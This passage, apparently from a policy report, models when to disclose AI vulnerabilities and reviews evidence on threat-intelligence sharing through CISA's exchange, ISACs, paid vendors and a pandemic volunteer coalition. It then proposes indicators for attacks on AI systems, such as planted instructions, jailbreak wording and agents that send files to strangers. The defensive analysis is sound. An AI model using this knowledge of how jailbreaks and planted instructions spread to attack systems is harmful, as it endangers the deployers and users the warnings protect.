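Publishing the warning works best unless few companies can act on it and attackers probably don't know about the flaw. Adding the technical detail is worthwhile only when the chance that attackers already know exceeds 76%, and adding the exploit only when it exceeds 90%. These thresholds don't depend on how many companies can act on the warning. Once attackers are definitely using the flaw, anything that helps defenders is worth publishing unless it would enable other attackers to use the flaw too.

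These inputs are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the 5% chance that attackers can turn a bare warning into an attack. If AI tools raise that chance to 30%, the loss in the second row rises from about $0.2 million to $0.7 million, and silence is better. PHP2Shell is mildly encouraging. The PHP team found no working exploit among those it examined on the evening when news of the flaws leaked, but this evidence covers only a few hours.

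With a jailbreak, $a$ is close to zero because users have nothing to switch off. The right side of the inequality is then close to zero too, so only the pressure on the developer or the warning to other developers can justify publication. If the attack is a plain-language request, the technical detail is as likely to help attackers as the exploit is (95%), so it is worth adding only when attackers are at least 89% likely to know it already.

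Security companies can also receive the exploit privately while everyone else gets the warning. In the last row of the table, this cuts the expected loss from $1.05 million to about $0.89 million if nobody leaks the exploit. Publishing it raises the loss to $1.66 million. The most useful things to publish early are therefore the product's name and the precaution to take. The exact wording of an attack adds little protection for most deployers and helps attackers most.

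### Measuring reuse

The developer of a hosted model could replace several of these guesses with measurements. When a finder reports an attack, the developer can search its earlier logs for the same method to estimate $q$. If the finder later publishes, the developer can count how many new accounts try the attack, how often they reword it and how long they continue. An agent's developer can also see how many customers change the relevant permission after a warning, which gives $a$.

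Estimating $u$ is harder because it requires comparing similar flaws that finders published in different amounts of detail. A bounty platform could randomly assign the level of detail for flaws of modest severity. It would also need to count successful attacks, which the honeypot study couldn't do.

Raw usage counts would exaggerate the harm from published jailbreaks, since many people try them out of curiosity. Suppose 40 accounts used a jailbreak in the month before publication and 4,000 in the month after, but only 10 of the first group and 200 of the second used it for a harmful task. Total use would have risen a hundredfold, but harmful use only twentyfold. The developer would still have to judge how many of those 200 users got help they couldn't have found elsewhere.

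## Whether shared and purchased warnings reach defenders who can act

A warning that names a product and a precaution prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can take the precaution in time. Organisations have exchanged and sold warnings about ordinary cyberattacks for years, and researchers have studied where some of those warnings go. Most of these studies look at indicators, the machine-readable signs of an attack, because security software can check for them without anyone reading a report.

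### The US government's free exchange

In 2016 CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that companies and government agencies use to send each other indicators in real time. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives yearly figures for AIS.

| Year | Indicators shared (millions) | Participants |
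|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

The number of indicators fell sharply in 2022 because a federal agency that had supplied about nine million of them stopped taking part. The number recovered in 2024 because one security company joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies.

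Even the 2024 recovery is probably overstated. The yearly total adds the collections together, and the company's share of each is about 4.4 million, which suggests that CISA counted the same indicators twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million, not much more than the year before. The count mostly reflects whether one large supplier is connected, since attacker activity surely didn't fall twelvefold between 2021 and 2022, as the count did.

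The indicators also had quality problems. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that the eight participants inspectors interviewed generally didn't find the information consistently useful. Most indicators came with too little context for anyone to decide how to act on them. Some were false positives, including harmless addresses, and an organisation that automatically blocks such an address may lose access to a legitimate website. The inspectors couldn't confirm the 2020 total because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and gave them contradictory documents.

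CISA has since added a score that shows how far other sources support an indicator. In the 2025 review, the ten participants who gave their views found the service useful and effective. But the inspectors had approached 135 participants, all ten who replied were private, and satisfied users may have been more willing to reply. CISA officials told DHS OIG that participants could cope with the number of indicators but struggled to pick out the ones relevant to their industry.

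AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is enough to buy a subscription from some leading commercial vendors. The scheme looks expensive only if nobody besides the participants benefits from it.

### What ISACs can show

IT-ISAC's *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025) argues that AIS also benefits thousands of companies that never joined it, because they receive its indicators through an ISAC or a security supplier. When Congress passed the information-sharing Act in 2015, analysts were still copying indicators out of spreadsheets by hand, and AIS helped to establish the automatic formats that replaced this. Security teams now have plenty of indicators and want the ones that concern their own industry, location and likely attackers. IT-ISAC therefore judges success by whether the information helps others reduce their risk, "not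 the number of indicators shared".

Warnings should be judged by whether they reach defenders who can act, and IT-ISAC gives two examples of warnings that did. In one, a member discovered an exploit for a vulnerability that had no fix. The member told the software's maker and gave the other members indicators of the attack, so they could protect themselves and their customers two weeks before the fix came out. In the other, a food company noticed odd bank transfers and told its own industry's ISAC, where several companies had seen something similar. An IT-ISAC member then investigated and uncovered a fraud campaign across several industries, and the ISACs notified the companies affected.

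But IT-ISAC chose these examples itself and doesn't say how many warnings went unused, so they are evidence that sharing can prevent harm but don't show how often it does.

An ISAC can repeat such successes only if its members keep contributing. In *To share or not to share*, Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019) surveyed the Swiss national ISAC, and 262 of its 424 members, all senior security managers, responded. In this ISAC, a member posts news of a threat on a message board, others comment, and those interested meet in person to exchange details.

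Members who expected help in return shared more often and commented on more of other members' posts. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Members who trusted their colleagues' information also shared more often, but hoping for a better reputation made no measurable difference. These are correlations between answers to a questionnaire, and active members may expect help because they have already received it. Still, the findings fit the economic argument that companies share when they expect something back. They suggest that a group for AI developers should keep its reporting form short and tell each sender what the recipients did with the warning.

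Mermoud and colleagues measured sharing rather than breaches. They point out that very few empirical studies examine private sharing, and that these rely on incident counts and aggregate data. Incident counts are hard to interpret because companies that join an ISAC tend to have larger security teams, which may prevent more breaches but also notice more of them.

An ISAC could avoid this problem by admitting applicants in random order and comparing those admitted with those still waiting. But serious breaches are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of companies suffer one each year and membership cuts that to 7.5%. A one-year trial would need about 2,000 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, roughly ten times the whole membership of the Swiss ISAC. For most sharing groups, it is more practical to measure the steps between sending a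 warning and preventing a breach.

### What an expensive subscription buys

Companies that want better warnings can buy threat intelligence from leading vendors for roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, but they seldom have any way to compare the vendors. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) were able to compare two of them in *A different cup of TI?* because one of the researchers was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both.

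Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%.

A method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough estimate of how much each vendor was missing. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 addresses that an attacker uses, and 77 addresses are on both lists, which is 4% of the two lists combined. If the vendors found their addresses independently, the second vendor's list is a fair sample of the attacker's addresses, and the first vendor had found 7.7% of that sample. The attacker would then have about 13,000 addresses, and each vendor would have found about one in thirteen. The true coverage is probably better, because vendors watch different customers' networks and so are less likely to see the same addresses.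 Some indicators may also be wrong or attributed to the wrong group. Even after a generous correction, each vendor's customers would still be missing many of the attacker's addresses.

When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first on average, though only 44 indicators allowed this comparison. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators appeared on four popular free lists, and the paid vendors listed those few first only about half the time.

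Cheaper sources have similar gaps. *Reading the Tea leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared a broad range of public and commercial lists in two periods two years apart and found consistent results. Of the 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses, 33 contained at least one address to which the internet had no route, so nobody could have launched most kinds of attack from it. At least one list may have included such addresses deliberately. Twenty-one of the 47 lists contained addresses that belonged to popular websites. In four of the six categories of threat, more than 97% of the addresses were on only one list.

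In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about ten million records that public sources had shared in a standard format between 2014 and 2023. About 38% of the records were duplicates within a single source. They found weak statistical evidence that sharing followed news reports of an attack by two to twelve days, which is too late for advance warning. Only 17% of the indicators in the newer version of the format specified their type.

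Their test of accuracy is harder to interpret. Of the indicators, 78% were recognised by at least one malware scanner, but for domain names (such as example.com) the figure was only 40%. An indicator that no scanner recognises may be a mistake, or it may be new information for defenders. The shared domain names tended to appear before the scanners detected them, while malicious files tended to appear afterwards.

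### Why customers accept the gaps

Paying customers were less concerned about poor coverage than about saving their analysts' time. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan, and found that they valued small, carefully checked sets of indicators. Only three mentioned price. One head of security said a commercial source had "a negative value" because its alarms were mostly false.

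This preference can make sense even for someone who only cares about stopping attacks. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, ten of which contain an attack, and its analysts can check 100 alarms.

| | Large set of indicators | Small set of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 500 | 10 |
| Alarms the analysts can check | 100 of 509 | 15 of 15 |
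| Attacks they find | About 2 | 5 |

The large set covers nearly twice as many attacks as the smaller one, but analysts using it find fewer than half as many. The large set stops more attacks if software can block every flagged email and the company can tolerate losing 500 harmless ones.

Customers also paid for things that an indicator can't provide, such as reports that explain an attack and the right to ask the vendor's analysts questions. They rarely measured whether any of this worked. One bank did test four vendors by asking them about an attacker it had already observed. One vendor knew nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right, so after a few more tests the bank kept those two. Geras and Schreck (2024) interviewed 25 experts for *The “Big Beast to Tackle”* and similarly concluded that organisations may struggle to check the quality of intelligence systematically.

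Warnings don't always reach the people they concern. Charities and other civil society groups were the third most common subject of the two vendors' reports, after governments and financial companies, but few can afford such a subscription. Free sources don't entirely solve this. Vectra AI's *Threat intelligence tools* (2026) puts the first-year cost of a small business's system at roughly $50,000 even when the tools are free. Vectra AI sells security products, so the figure may be high, but someone still has to install the software and deal with its alarms.

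In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) planted traceable network addresses in program files and followed them from one security company to the next. When companies passed an address on, somebody almost always acted to disrupt the apparent threat. The weak points were companies that shared only some of what they found and "bottleneck" companies that delayed sharing for hours or days. A warning may therefore do a lot of good even if most of the industry never lists it, as long as it quickly reaches a company that can block the attack.

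### The pandemic volunteers

In March 2020 a security specialist at Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which gave its warnings to anyone. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues also joined, and *Helping hands* (2022) reports their study of the coalition's main product, a free list of malicious domain names that other organisations could block.

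The coalition admitted 738 members to the group that could submit indicators, but only 47 did so, and ten people supplied 90% of the submissions. Most of the domains on the list came from security companies instead.

The coalition's method of checking made this worse. It normally added a domain to the list automatically only if at least ten scanning services had already flagged it as malicious. That kept mistakes rare, but only about 5% of the members' domains passed, and the list drifted towards ordinary fraud that established systems could already recognise. Of the domains on the list, 2.6% contained a word related to the pandemic, slightly fewer than contained "whatsapp".

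The list still helped. Before the coalition listed them, 58.4% of all its domains had already been disabled or were covered by Google's browser warnings, compared with only 25.1% of pandemic-related domains. The coalition was therefore ahead of these defences on about three-quarters of the pandemic-related domains. Most of the benefit was in ordinary fraud, however, because only about 920 of the roughly 19,500 domains on which the coalition was ahead were related to the pandemic.

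Several scanning services had usually flagged these domains already, so the coalition mainly passed this knowledge to defenders who lacked it. The clearest case is Quad9, a free service that looks up internet addresses and blocks malicious ones. Before Quad9 adopted the coalition's list in May 2020, it at one point blocked only 30% of the domains on it. Afterwards it blocked nearly all of them, without its users having to read a warning or change a setting.

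However, when the researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their listing, 71% were already unavailable, which left little to protect against. The coalition rarely removed a domain, so the list gradually filled with addresses that were no longer dangerous and might later belong to someone innocent.

### What an indicator of an attack on a model would be

All of this evidence comes from ordinary attacks, where an indicator is usually an address or a file. Some attacks on AI systems leave the same traces, and existing services can handle those. Others consist of language or of an agent's behaviour, which are harder to put into machine-readable form. The lifetimes in the table are judgements based on how ordinary attacks work.

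| Sign of an attack | How soon it goes stale | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of a jailbreak or planted instruction | When somebody rewords it, perhaps within hours | Developers, makers of filters |
| Web address that hosts planted text or receives stolen data | When the attacker moves, often within days | Deployers, network and browser companies |
| Digital fingerprint of a tampered model file | Never for that file, but any change to the file gives a new fingerprint | Sites that distribute models, deployers |
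| Account that repeatedly attacks a hosted model | When the attacker opens another account | Developers |
| Suspicious sequence of actions, such as an agent reading outside mail and then sending files to a stranger | When attackers change their method, perhaps after months | Deployers, developers |

How much a delay matters depends on the indicator's lifetime. If attackers abandon an indicator after $m$ days on average, and are equally likely to do so on any day, the share still in use after a delay of $d$ days is

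$$e^{-d/m}$$

If web addresses last five days on average, 82% are still useful as indicators after one day but only 0.2% after thirty. If sequences of actions last 200 days on average, 86% are still useful after thirty. A month's delay, like the one between the two commercial vendors, would therefore make a list of addresses nearly useless, but a description of how an agent behaves under attack would keep most of its value.

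Indicators such as network addresses should also carry an expiry date. Li and colleagues found that some lists kept an address for 30 days and others for 90, regardless of what the attacker was doing. A group that shares addresses used against AI agents could drop each one after a week unless a member had seen it again. A fingerprint of a tampered model file needs no expiry date, because the file doesn't become less dangerous over time.

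The exact wording of an attack prompt becomes outdated too quickly to be a good indicator for most recipients. Developers can still use it to find related attempts in their logs, using software that compares texts by meaning. Deployers would find a description of the suspicious behaviour more useful.

Sharing suspicious accounts requires more care than sharing web addresses. If developers exchanged lists of suspicious accounts, one mistaken suspension could lock a good-faith researcher out of several companies' models. Developers should therefore investigate a shared account before suspending it, and tell the others if it turns out to be harmless.

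### Checking and delivering AI warnings

A sharing group for AI can avoid the coalition's mistake of waiting until many detectors flag a threat. The coalition relied on other companies' scanners partly because its volunteers couldn't check so many domains by hand. But AI developers can test a reported jailbreak automatically, and the maker of an agent can try a planted instruction on a copy without access to real data. If an attack works in such a test, the group should issue a warning even if no filter detects it.

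Quad9's example suggests sending warnings first to the companies that can protect the most people. For a hosted model, that is the developer. For agents, it may be the maker of a framework other companies build on, or an email provider that can remove planted text before any agent reads it. These companies also have staff to deal with technical indicators.

A group should also find out how much it depends on its largest contributor, since AIS lost more than nine-tenths of its indicators when one agency left. The risk is greater for a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, where one withdrawal could remove much of what the other members receive. Accepting reports from outside researchers and from contractors who do testing would reduce that risk, and so would buying flaws from independent finders.

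### Counting the harm that a warning prevents

The number of jailbreaks or indicators in a shared collection is easy to publish but is a poor measure of protection. Suppose 1,000 companies use a vulnerable agent. If 60% of them receive a warning, half of those understand what to do, and 70% of those do it before an attack, the warning protects 210 companies. Sending twice as many indicators would not raise that number, but adding a clear instruction that increases the share who understand what to do from 50% to 80% would protect another 126.

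A group can test each of these steps. Following Galloway and colleagues, it could send out a harmless test indicator and record which members' systems detect it and how soon. To improve its wording, it could send the usual technical notice to a random half of the deployers and, on the same day, send the other half a notice that begins with the setting to change. The agent's developer could then count how many customers in each half changed the setting.

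Developers of hosted models can also estimate how many attacks a warning prevented. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards after a warning and logs 400 attempts to use the attack over the following week. If the attack used to work 30% of the time and now works 2% of the time, the change prevented about 112 attacks from succeeding. If the developer would have noticed the attack by itself three days later, the sharing group can take credit only for the attacks stopped during those three days. This estimate is rough, but it comes much closer to IT-ISAC's own standard than a count of indicators does. The proposed AI-ISAC could ask its members for one after every serious warning.
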